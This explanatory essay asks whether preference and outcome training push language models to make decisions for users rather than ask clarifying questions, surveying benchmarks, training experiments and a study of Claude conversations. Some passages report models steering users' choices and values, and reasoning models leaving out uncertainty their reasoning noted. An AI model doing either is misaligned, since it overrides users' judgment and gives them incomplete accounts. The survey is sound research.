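# Do AI training and alignment methods favor replacing human judgment over assisting it?

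## What it means to replace or assist human judgment

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can handle the same request in quite different ways. Suppose the head of a small software company asks for a hiring plan for next year. One model returns a finished plan for four engineers and a salesperson, with the first two hires starting in March and everyone in the London office. Another returns the two questions the plan mostly depends on: whether she would rather finish the delayed product or sell more of the old one, and how much cash she wants left in December. It also sketches the hires that would follow from each answer. The finished plan saves her an afternoon, but it also sets her company's priorities, possibly without her noticing. The second response leaves those priorities to her, along with more of the work.

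Critics say that the way AI companies train, equip, test and sell models pushes those models toward the finished plan. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a Stanford survey, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a technical version of this complaint, that tuning a model on preferences between single replies can make it a worse collaborator. They also warn against putting a person in the loop indiscriminately, because needless checking slows the work. A manager who had already stated her priorities would find the two questions irritating.

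### Labor and judgment

In *automation*, the AI carries out a task with little or no human input after the request. In *augmentation*, the AI helps a person who keeps doing, steering or deciding part of the task. The difference is a matter of degree. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort conversations with Claude on a five-step Human Agency Scale: the AI acts alone (H1), acts with minimal human input (H2), works as an equal partner (H3), assists a human who leads (H4), or leaves the human in complete control (H5). They count H1 and H2 as automation and the rest as augmentation.

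Involvement of this sort is a different thing from *human judgment*, which means a person's decisions about goals, trade-offs and whether a result is acceptable. Three economists, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, give a narrower and more exact definition, starting from the standard model of choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker picks an action $x$ from a set $X$. The payoff $u(x,\theta)$ depends on the action and on some unknown fact about the world, $\theta$. A prediction $s$ narrows down $\theta$, leaving the probabilities $F(\theta \mid s)$, and the best action solves

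$$\max_{x \in X} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s).$$

The standard model takes the payoff function $u$ as known. Agrawal and colleagues instead treat it as something that takes effort to work out, and they call that work judgment.

Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine predicts a 10% chance of fraud and that approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $500. Approval then costs $50 on average. If refusing an honest customer costs $20 in lost goodwill, refusal costs $18 on average and the bank should refuse. If it costs $100, refusal costs $90 on average and the bank should approve. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the right decision depends on how much the bank minds offending customers, which a better fraud detector won't determine.

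A person can delegate all the labor of a task and still make every decision. The manager could decide the headcount, the order of hires and the budget, have the model write the twelve pages, then read them and send back whatever she dislikes. Spreadsheets did something similar in accounting. Agrawal and colleagues recount that spreadsheets took over the tedious recalculation bookkeepers used to do and made accountants and analysts far more productive. Conversely, somebody can spend three hours polishing a plan with a chatbot, rewriting every paragraph, and never question the priorities in the model's first reply. Most observers would call that augmentation, even though the person left the important decision to the model.

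*Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026) lists what remains for people once AI does the well-specified parts of programming: deciding what to build, deciding whether the output is correct, and taking responsibility for it. According to the paper, this work resists automation. That is a reasonable view of what companies ought to reserve for people, but it is less convincing as a prediction. When a request leaves the priorities open, a model that writes a complete plan has to choose them by default.

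The idea that machines should leave decisions to people is much older than language models. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted people to set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work. He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen while a computer "clerk" draws the views he asks for and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road on midsummer mornings. Licklider thought machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most things,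 and that the period of working together before then might last 10 years or 500.

### Users and raters

AI training could replace the judgment of users, like the manager with her hiring plan, or of raters, the people who compare model outputs during development so that their choices can steer the training.

For users, the issue is whether a trained model makes decisions they would otherwise have made. When a user hands over a decision, that is weak evidence that training encouraged this, since people delegate for their own reasons. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) uses an economic model to show that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

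For raters, the issue is whether developers are taking people out of the process that decides what good behavior is. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), developers face pressure to do so because AI systems produce longer and more complicated outputs, raters have limited time to judge them, and raters' mistakes become part of the next model. Developers can respond by giving raters better help or by using fewer of them. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model does the rating. Ziems and colleagues describe the method's aim as keeping humans only where they are most necessary, which stops short of removing them.

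Whether a training method replaces human raters does not determine whether the resulting model replaces its users' judgment. AI raters applying a principle such as "leave important choices to the user" could produce a very deferential model, while thousands of human raters who like finished answers could produce one that decides everything for its users.

### How training shapes a reply

Developers build a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about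 the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers next train the model on examples of questions with good answers to teach it the form of a conversation.

*Preference training*, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback or RLHF, starts from comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two replies and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into a score, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply a number $r$ and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring reply $A$ to reply $B$ is

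$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of one point means 73%, and a gap of two means 88%. Developers then train a second language model, the *reward model*, to produce such a score for any prompt and reply. For every comparison in the data, the training tries to make the following loss small:

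$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen reply two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below, an error that training corrects strongly. In the last step, the main model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The score only approximates what people want, so developers also limit how far the model can drift from its starting point.

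Nothing in these formulas favors the finished hiring plan over the two questions. The reward model learns a one-point advantage for whichever response raters choose 73% of the time, and reinforcement learning then trains the AI toward that kind of response. Any bias toward the plan has to come from the raters' comparisons. One possible source is the *single-turn reward*, a score for one response without regard to how the conversation continues. A rater who compares two opening replies never sees the plan that the manager would have got after answering the questions.

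The reward model also bears on the economists' definition. In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues assumed that finding out what people value was not a prediction problem, and that AI could not infer payoffs that reside with humans. Developers train a reward model to make something close to that inference, at least for the average rater. The model has no information about the manager or her cash position beyond what she types.

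*Outcome training*, which Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards a model based on an automatic check of its finished work, such as whether a program passes its tests. It improves performance on tasks that can be checked this way.

Two things besides training methods affect how a model behaves or how developers see it. A *scaffold* is the software around a model (instructions, tools, permissions, loops) that makes it an agent, able to act over many steps. The scaffold may require the agent to ask before deleting a file, or instruct it never to ask anything. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models and to check whether a change in training helped.

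### Which of these are alignment methods

Researchers use "alignment" in several senses. Ziems and colleagues adopt a 2021 definition in which an aligned model is helpful, harmless and honest.

| Mechanism | What it mainly affects | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Knowledge and general ability | Capability training |
| Preference training | Which replies the model tends to give | Alignment technique |
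| AI raters with written principles | Who judges the replies | Alignment technique |
| Outcome training | Success on checkable tasks | Capability training |
| Scaffold | What the agent may do, and when it must ask | Product design |
| Benchmark | Which improvements developers notice | Measurement |
| Commercial incentives | Which products companies build | Business |

These categories overlap. Lambert describes preference training as mostly about style and subtle preferences, but says it also brings a smaller gain in capability. "Helpful" could describe either reply to the manager, so a developer who rewarded finished plans could sincerely call the result aligned.

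Still, the answer depends on why models decide too much. If outcome training is the cause, then AI training favors replacing judgment, but alignment methods may not contribute to the problem and may even reduce it. If the cause is a scaffold that doesn't let the model ask questions, a company could fix the problem quickly without retraining the model.

### What would show a push from training

If a study finds that a model rarely asks its users questions, the cause could be its training, users who wanted finished work, a scaffold that discourages questions, or tasks that needed none. Comparing two companies' products does little to identify the cause, because their base models, training and scaffolds all differ.

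A convincing test would train two versions of one base model that differ in a single aspect of training, such as whether raters judged single replies or whole conversations. Researchers would give both versions the same scaffold and tasks, then count how often each asks a *clarifying question* (a question to the user, before acting, about what they want), how often it lays out options and leaves the choice to the user, and how often it decides without doing either. Some tasks should lack a priority that only the user can supply, and others should be complete. Without the complete tasks, a model that asked about everything would look best. The difference between the two versions should also go in the same direction across several base models and kinds of work before researchers call the push toward replacing judgment systematic.

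The raw pretrained model is a poor control here. When it follows a question about the president with text about plant breeders' rights, it is not deferring to anyone. Comparing the two versions' questions means little unless both can hold a conversation.

Lambert describes how the Allen Institute for AI released a second version of its small open model OLMoE Instruct, changing the post-training (the stages after pretraining) but leaving most of the pretraining the same. The model's average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48, which suggests that post-training alone can change a model substantially. Those averages don't show whether the new version asks users more or fewer questions than the old one.

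## Preference training and what it rewards in conversation

The usual criticism of preference training is that it discourages models from asking questions. A rater who compares a finished hiring plan with a response that asks the manager two questions may feel that the second assistant hasn't started the work. If enough raters feel that way, training will make models ask fewer such questions, even when asking would have led to a better plan.

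### When a question is worth asking

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manager's request leaves two readings open: she may want to finish the delayed product, or to sell more of the old one. The model's best guess from her wording is that she wants to finish the product, and that guess is right with probability 0.6. A plan built on the right priority is worth 1 to her. A plan built on the wrong one is worth 0.2, because she can reuse the salary figures. A question costs her 0.15 in time and irritation. Writing the plan straight away is worth, on average,

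$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

If the model asks first and then writes the plan she wants, she ends up with $1 - 0.15 = 0.85$, so the model should ask.

For other numbers, let $p$ be the probability that the best guess is right, $w$ the worth of a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of a question. Answering is worth $p + (1-p)w$ and asking is worth $1-c$, so asking is better when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{1-w}.$$

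With the manager's numbers, the threshold is $1 - 0.15/0.8 = 0.8125$, so the model should ask whenever its reading is less than about 81% likely to be right. If a wrong plan were nearly as useful as a right one, with a value of 0.8, the threshold would drop to 25% and the model should proceed without asking.

The calculation slightly overstates the value of asking because it assumes that her reply settles the matter. If the model would still get the priority wrong one time in ten after her reply, asking is worth 0.77, which is more than 0.68. But if the plan that follows her reply is right less than about 79% of the time, not asking is better. A vague question like "Can you tell me more?" could easily leave the model below that 79%.

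It also treats a silent guess as the only alternative to asking. A model can write the plan and state in the first line that it assumed she wants to finish the product. If that makes a wrong plan quick to spot and redo, so that it is worth 0.6 instead of 0.2, answering is worth 0.84, nearly the same as asking. A model that asks few questions but states its assumptions isn't necessarily overriding anyone's judgment.

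In the original example, the 0.85 arrives only at the end of the conversation. A rater who sees just the next message sees the 0.15 of bother but not the plan that the question leads to. To score the question fairly, the rater has to imagine the manager's reply and the plan the model would write from it, then compare that plan with a real one on the screen. If most raters pick the real one, training makes the model write more plans and ask fewer questions, even if nobody involved believes that a model should set the manager's priorities.

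### An early test of the effect

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in models that are now several generations old. *Grounding* is the linguists' term for reaching a shared understanding in conversation. The researchers counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments such as "I see". They sampled 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charitable donations. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write the next message from the conversation so far and compared it with the person's actual message. GPT-4 labeled the messages.

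GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain any of these acts. Human supporters asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their turns, and GPT-3.5 in 10.8%. Human supporters asked clarifying questions in about 3% of their turns, and GPT-3.5 never did. In the English lessons, the teachers and the model asked follow-up questions about equally often (12.0% and 11.6%), so the gap depends a good deal on the kind of conversation.

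To find which training stage was responsible, the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at ten points during each stage. *Supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates example conversations, made no measurable difference. They then applied *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a form of preference training that uses the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. The longer DPO ran, the worse the model scored. The correlation between training steps and the score was −0.78 for clarifying questions, −0.70 for follow-ups and −0.89 for acknowledgments.

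That score is Cohen's kappa, which here measures whether the model asks questions at the same points in a conversation as the human did, corrected for chance, not how often it asks. Between the two stages, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of turns, while clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, a difference within the margin of error. In this run, preference training mainly made the timing of the model's questions match the human's less closely.

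The preferences in the Mistral run came from AI-generated labels. To test human preferences, Shaikh and colleagues used existing versions of Llama 7B. Some were trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers commonly pair with a reward model. After PPO, the frequency of the three acts fell by an average of 7.0% and agreement with humans fell by 39.0%. After DPO, they fell by 12.1% and 42.5%.

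They also found a likely source of the problem in UltraFeedback, the collection of comparisons they used for Mistral, where 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A model trained on those pairs learns that replies with questions are preferred less often. Instructions alone didn't fix the problem. When the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to ask more questions, it asked follow-ups in 42.3% of turns, about 1.5 times as often as the human supporters, and still at poorly chosen moments.

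### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

If raters undervalue clarifying questions because they can't see what follows, the obvious remedy is to show them. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tried this with simulated users instead of people. They used short factual questions whose meaning can depend on who is asking. In one example, GPT-4 and Gemini each answered using a single meaning of "football" without asking which game the user meant.

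Each simulated user has a target answer. The model proposes several clarifying questions, a language model playing the user replies to each in line with that target, and a model then gives a final answer. A question earns credit for every user who ends up with the target answer, and a direct answer earns credit for every user whose target it matches. Ties go to the direct answer so that training doesn't reward needless questions. The researchers then ranked the responses by credit and used the rankings as preferences for DPO.

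They compared this with preferences from Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much the model's answers overlap with the answers users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
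| Always asks, preferences from single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, preferences from final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Training on preferences from single replies helped Llama 2 and made Llama 3 slightly worse. Preferences from final answers beat those from single replies by 4 to 6 points on all three models. Every model in the last three rows of the table asks a question every time, so the table shows that looking ahead to the final answer selects better questions. Zhang and colleagues speculate that single-turn ratings make models ask too rarely, but these rows don't test that.

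A separate version of each model could choose between asking and answering. After supervised fine-tuning alone, these versions asked in 12% to 43% of cases. After training on final answers, they asked in 56% to 61%, and their answers also improved. But they were not much good at identifying which questions were ambiguous. The Llama 2 version's choices agreed with human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

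Real users seem to like clarifying questions once they have benefited from them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 180 people worked through everyday decisions, with or without clarifying questions from the assistant. People who got questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. The researchers had planted violations of an explicit constraint in some answers, and people were more likely to accept a violation when it concerned the part of the decision that the questions had covered.

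This complicates the critics' case. A clarifying question lets the user make one of the decisions, but it may also make them less critical of the answer. The number of questions a model asks is therefore only a rough guide to how much its users still rely on their own judgment.

### How often newer models ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat rather than simulated replies. The assistants clarified something in 2% of their turns, and the users in 6%. In a comparison set where people played the assistant, they also clarified in 2% of turns, but a human assistant who had understood the request had less need to ask. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the AI systems and in 3% with the human assistants, though the tasks weren't the same.

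Older models nearly always answered ambiguous questions instead of asking what the user meant. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten such models, including GPT-4.1, on questions like "Who played Annie?", whose answer depends on whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version. When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly flagged about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers asked the question itself, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and the model that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of cases. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards whatever raters find helpful, but they didn't vary the training to test this. The models also flagged many clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their apparent awareness of ambiguity may be a tendency to say yes.

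Scores on this kind of test rose sharply with the models of 2025. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 500 simulated requests that each left out crucial information. OpenAI's o3 scored the replies, deducting points for questions that missed the main gap. The average score was 24%, and twelve of the older models scored under 10%. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, the newest models in the test, scored between 62% and 81%. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 67%, but adding almost anything to the request, even a word limit, lowered its score.

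Agents with longer tasks ask less consistently. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested models on office tasks with missing information, running each model for 100 sessions with a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on incomplete or ambiguous tasks. Averaged over the models, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs on three scaffolds and in 26.6% on a fourth. Preference training can't explain that difference, because the same models ran on every scaffold.

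Asking more questions doesn't always improve a conversation. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whole dialogues and penalizes extra turns, much like the hiring example. A model called K2-Think V2 had a fairly high success rate but took so many turns that its total score was strongly negative. GPT-4.1, which hardly ever asked questions in Su and Cardie's test, came close to the best possible total. Long dialogues seem to cause the opposite problem. In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), most models, especially the smaller ones, asked too little as the conversation went on.

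### When users hand over the decision

A model may fully understand a request such as "just tell me what to do," but the question remains whether it should make the choice for the user.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for cases where the AI might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over decisions and actions that ought to express the user's own values. They call this *disempowerment potential*, because a transcript rarely shows what the person would have wanted on reflection. A smaller Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest. On a validation set, the larger model's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. Two of the four researchers, including the lead, worked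 at Anthropic, Claude's developer, and the data came from its service.

In severe cases of handing over actions, a user outsources many decisions across different parts of life. In one cluster of conversations, people came back 50 to 100 times or more for romantic messages to send word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Having Claude write code doesn't count as handing over actions, and deferring to Claude isn't necessarily a problem.

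Severe cases were rare. Distortion of beliefs was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations, and each of the other kinds occurred in between 0.01% and 0.1%. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development. In 0.018% of all conversations, the transcript suggested that a user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. Some of these users wrote "It wasn't me". Users had usually asked for the scripts and verdicts, and few objected to them.

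In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation, for all three kinds. Ratings fell well below average only where the transcript showed signs that users had already acted on the AI's word or adopted its moral verdict. Those signs often included regret. A developer who trained on these ratings alone would therefore mostly be using approval given before any regret set in. But nobody rated the same conversation with a more reserved reply, so the data can't show that users liked the AI *because* it decided for them.

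The study's last experiment comes closest to testing preference training itself. The researchers generated 360 conversations designed to lead a model to take over, and drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A preference model (or reward model), trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, then picked the best out of 2, 4 or more of them. Picking from a larger pool selects more strongly for whatever the preference model favors, so if it favored replies that took over, their share of the chosen replies should have grown with the pool. That share did not change substantially.

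This preference model neither rewarded nor penalized Claude for deciding for people. That finding comes only from invented conversations, and the grader sometimes changed its classification over a phrase like "but you know best". Because every reply came from a finished model, the experiment also can't show what effect earlier rounds of training had already had.

Models from different companies vary widely in how they handle such requests. In another part of *HumanAgencyBench*, a simulated user asks the model to make an important life decision, promises to act on the answer, and argues that the model should decide, for instance because the user is under stress. Models score higher when they leave the decision to the user. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 48.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. The typical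 reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action, which many people would consider good advice.

The same Anthropic models came last, at 25.1%, on a test of respect for unusual values. In this test, a simulated user who cares strongly about something like palindromes must choose between that and, say, more money, and the model loses points for steering the user toward the money. A model can be careful to leave a decision with the user while still steering them away from their own values. Human judgment includes both the decision and the values behind it, so a single score for "deference" would hide the difference.

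### What developers write down

According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often supplement preference ratings with training data generated from written specifications of good behavior, though human feedback still has a central role.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. It accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude needn't teach programming to someone who only wants working code. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda.

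These rules are sensible, but they don't cover the hiring plan. The manager would endorse having the model write twelve pages for her, but she might not endorse its choice of priorities. The model may make that choice without any agenda, simply because a plan needs priorities.

The studies of deference don't test whether models follow the constitution. Sturgeon and colleagues published their benchmark in 2025, before the constitution came out, and the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analyzed also predate it. A proper test would involve training one model with the constitution's passages on autonomy and one without, then giving both the same requests.

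### The method or what raters see

Showing raters the whole conversation would remove most, but not all, of the distortion in the hiring example. Suppose 100 managers send the same request. Sixty want to finish the product and 40 want to sell the old one, and each compares the immediate plan with the complete conversation that starts with a question. The 60 choose the plan, which gives them 1 rather than 0.85, and the 40 choose the question, which gives them 0.85 rather than 0.2. The plan wins 60 to 40, and the reward model scores it about 0.4 points higher, even though asking is better by 0.17 on average.

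A comparison records which reply somebody preferred but not by how much, so 60 managers who were slightly better off outvote 40 who were much worse off. This happens whenever the best guess is right more than half the time but less than about 81% of the time. The fault is inherent in pairwise preference training. Averaging the outcomes across users, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids it. Scoring how the conversation turns out would also avoid it. This is the idea behind CollabLLM, a method that simulates future turns.

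The rest of the bias against questions probably comes from what raters see and what developers tell them to value. DPO worsened the timing of Mistral's questions in the 2023 experiment but improved the questions that Llama and Gemma asked a year later. Only in the later experiment did the labels take account of the final answer. The two experiments also used different tasks and measures, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. None of these studies trained one copy of a model on real people's ratings of single replies and another on their ratings of whole conversations, which would settle the question.

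Longer conversations would do less to reduce deference. A user who gets a ready-made message for a difficult relative may be delighted and give the conversation a top rating when it ends, but wish a week later that they had written the message themselves.

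## Outcome training and practice without a human partner

In outcome training, a program checks the finished work instead of a human rater, and many tasks don't include a user either. Critics infer that an agent trained this way will learn to work alone. Developers use tasks with testable results, such as fixing bugs. The hiring plan couldn't be one of these tasks, because no automatic check can determine whether the manager should finish the delayed product, but critics worry that habits from testable work will carry over to requests like hers.

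### Eight attempts at one bug

For a software task, developers set up an *environment* with a copy of some code, a bug report, and tests that the model can't see. The model makes an *attempt*, in which it reads files, edits them and runs commands until it marks the work as finished or reaches the step limit. A program runs the tests and scores the attempt 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. An algorithm then updates the model to make its actions in successful attempts more likely.

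A common algorithm for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares the attempts with each other. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}.$$

A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

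Suppose a user reports that an export shows dates in the wrong order but doesn't say which order is right. The model makes eight attempts at a fix. Five put the day first and pass. Two break something else and fail. In the remaining attempt, the model stops to ask which order the user wants, and since nobody answers, the attempt ends with the code unchanged and scores 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each passing attempt gets $0.375/0.484 = 0.77$. The attempt that asked gets $-0.625/0.484 = -1.29$, the same as the two that broke the code.

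This penalty arises because no user was there to answer, not because of reinforcement learning itself. If somebody had replied "day first" and that attempt had then passed, six of the eight attempts would have succeeded. The attempt that asked would have received +0.58, the seven that guessed would have averaged −0.08, and the update would have made asking more common.

If all seven guesses had failed, every attempt would have scored 0, and GRPO would have had nothing to compare. Critics tend to overlook that training alone therefore discourages questions only on tasks the model sometimes solves without asking. On those tasks, asking is often a waste of time. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* that the prompts in existing agent datasets are deliberately precise and self-contained. The harm arises if a model that learned not to ask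 about complete requests also stops asking about vague ones.

### Abstaining before and after outcome training

The closest test of this is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which collects more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as posed. In a typical case, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. A model *abstains* if its response avoids a definitive answer, whether that response is a request for the weight, a note that it is missing or just "I don't know."

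The researchers tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. On most kinds of question, abstention improved during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then got worse during outcome training on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, which fits the critics' account. But on questions with missing context, like the one about the dog, abstention dropped sharply earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the examples at that stage included too few such questions. They also didn't count clarifying questions separately, so the later decline could mean that the model gave fewer caveats, not that it asked fewer questions.

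Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models' written reasoning often mentioned uncertainty that their final answers left out. This is weaker evidence about outcome training, because both models learned to reason by imitating other models' solutions.

Whether a model learns to stop or guess depends heavily on the rewards. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) analyzes a reward of $b$ for "I don't know" and $r$ for a correct answer. If the model is right with probability $p$, GRPO favors answering roughly when $pr > b$. Ordinary outcome training gives no reward for stopping, so $b = 0$ and even a 5% chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

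Their small model was right about 70% of the time on school mathematics when it answered, so training should keep it answering as long as the reward for "I don't know" is less than about 70% of the reward for a correct answer. In runs where the reward for "I don't know" was low enough by comparison, the trained model still answered at least 60% of new problems. In runs where it was too high, the model answered at most 20% and gave up on many problems it could have solved.

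Training can also reward a model for explaining why it can't answer a question. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that was rewarded both for declining unanswerable questions and for explaining what was missing. The paper reports that the model became more reliable at both.

None of these studies trained the same model both with and without a user to answer its questions, so none isolates the effect of a missing user on how often a model asks. *SpeakRL* (2025) calls it uncertain whether simple outcome rewards can teach agents to ask consistently. But GPT-5 and Grok 4, both trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, were among the best at asking for missing information in Sturgeon and colleagues' test. If outcome training does suppress questions, other parts of those models' training offset that effect.

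### Putting a user back

Adding someone to answer the model's questions is necessary, but it may not be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a 7B model on questions about financial tables. Some were ambiguous, such as a request for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table listed two years. GPT-4o served as the *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user, and had access to the intended year. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for an accurate answer, and they tested the model with and without each.

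| Added reward | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 |
| Information gained | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 |
| Bonus for asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 |

With a cooperative user and a reward for accuracy alone, the model still asked clarifying questions about fewer than one in ten ambiguous queries. This is probably because it never asked before reinforcement learning began, and GRPO can only reinforce behavior that appears in the sampled attempts. Li and colleagues sampled five attempts per query, so if a model asks 1% of the time, about 95% of these groups contain no question to compare with a guess. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO also gives every turn of a conversation the same credit, so if the agent later fails the task,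 a useful question is penalized too.

Sun and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their starting model already asked questions on about half of vague software tasks. When they trained it with a simulated user but no penalty for bothersome questions, it increasingly asked things that the user couldn't answer or would have had to look up. In the hiring example, this is like putting no penalty on questions to the manager, which makes asking worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of success at all. Outcome training with a user can evidently produce too few questions or too many, depending on the starting model and the penalty for asking.

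### What makes a question worth asking

CIGAsk measures the value of a question by how much the reply helps a frozen copy of the model predict the correct answer:

$$\text{gain} = \log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{reply included}) - \log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{reply removed}).$$

If the reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and the question earns 0.3 times that, or 0.42. A request for "more context" that only makes the user repeat the query earns almost nothing. This reward mainly teaches the model what to ask. The model learns when to ask from the bonus, which adds 0.3 for asking on an ambiguous query and subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask on one or for asking on a clear query. The bonus requires someone to label which queries are ambiguous. The full method also made the model ask on 26% of clear queries, which real users might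 find tiresome.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, ICML, 2026) applies much the same idea to customer service agents. A separate 1.7B-parameter model, the clarifier, can ask the simulated user a question after each of the agent's actions. Its reward is the change in the log-probability of the user's true goal, averaged over the words of the goal. Staying silent earns zero, so a question that only adds confusion scores worse than no question. The simulated user reveals details only in response to specific questions, so that the clarifier can't earn the reward with vague ones.

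Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked an average of 1.2 questions per task. An ordinary 8B model in the same role asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success to 23.0%. Another version of the clarifier, trained on a language model's ratings of question quality, lowered an agent's success from 14.3% to 8.0% in an airline setting that the clarifier hadn't trained on. That estimate is rough because there were only 50 airline tasks, but it suggests that a question can get a high rating and still not help.

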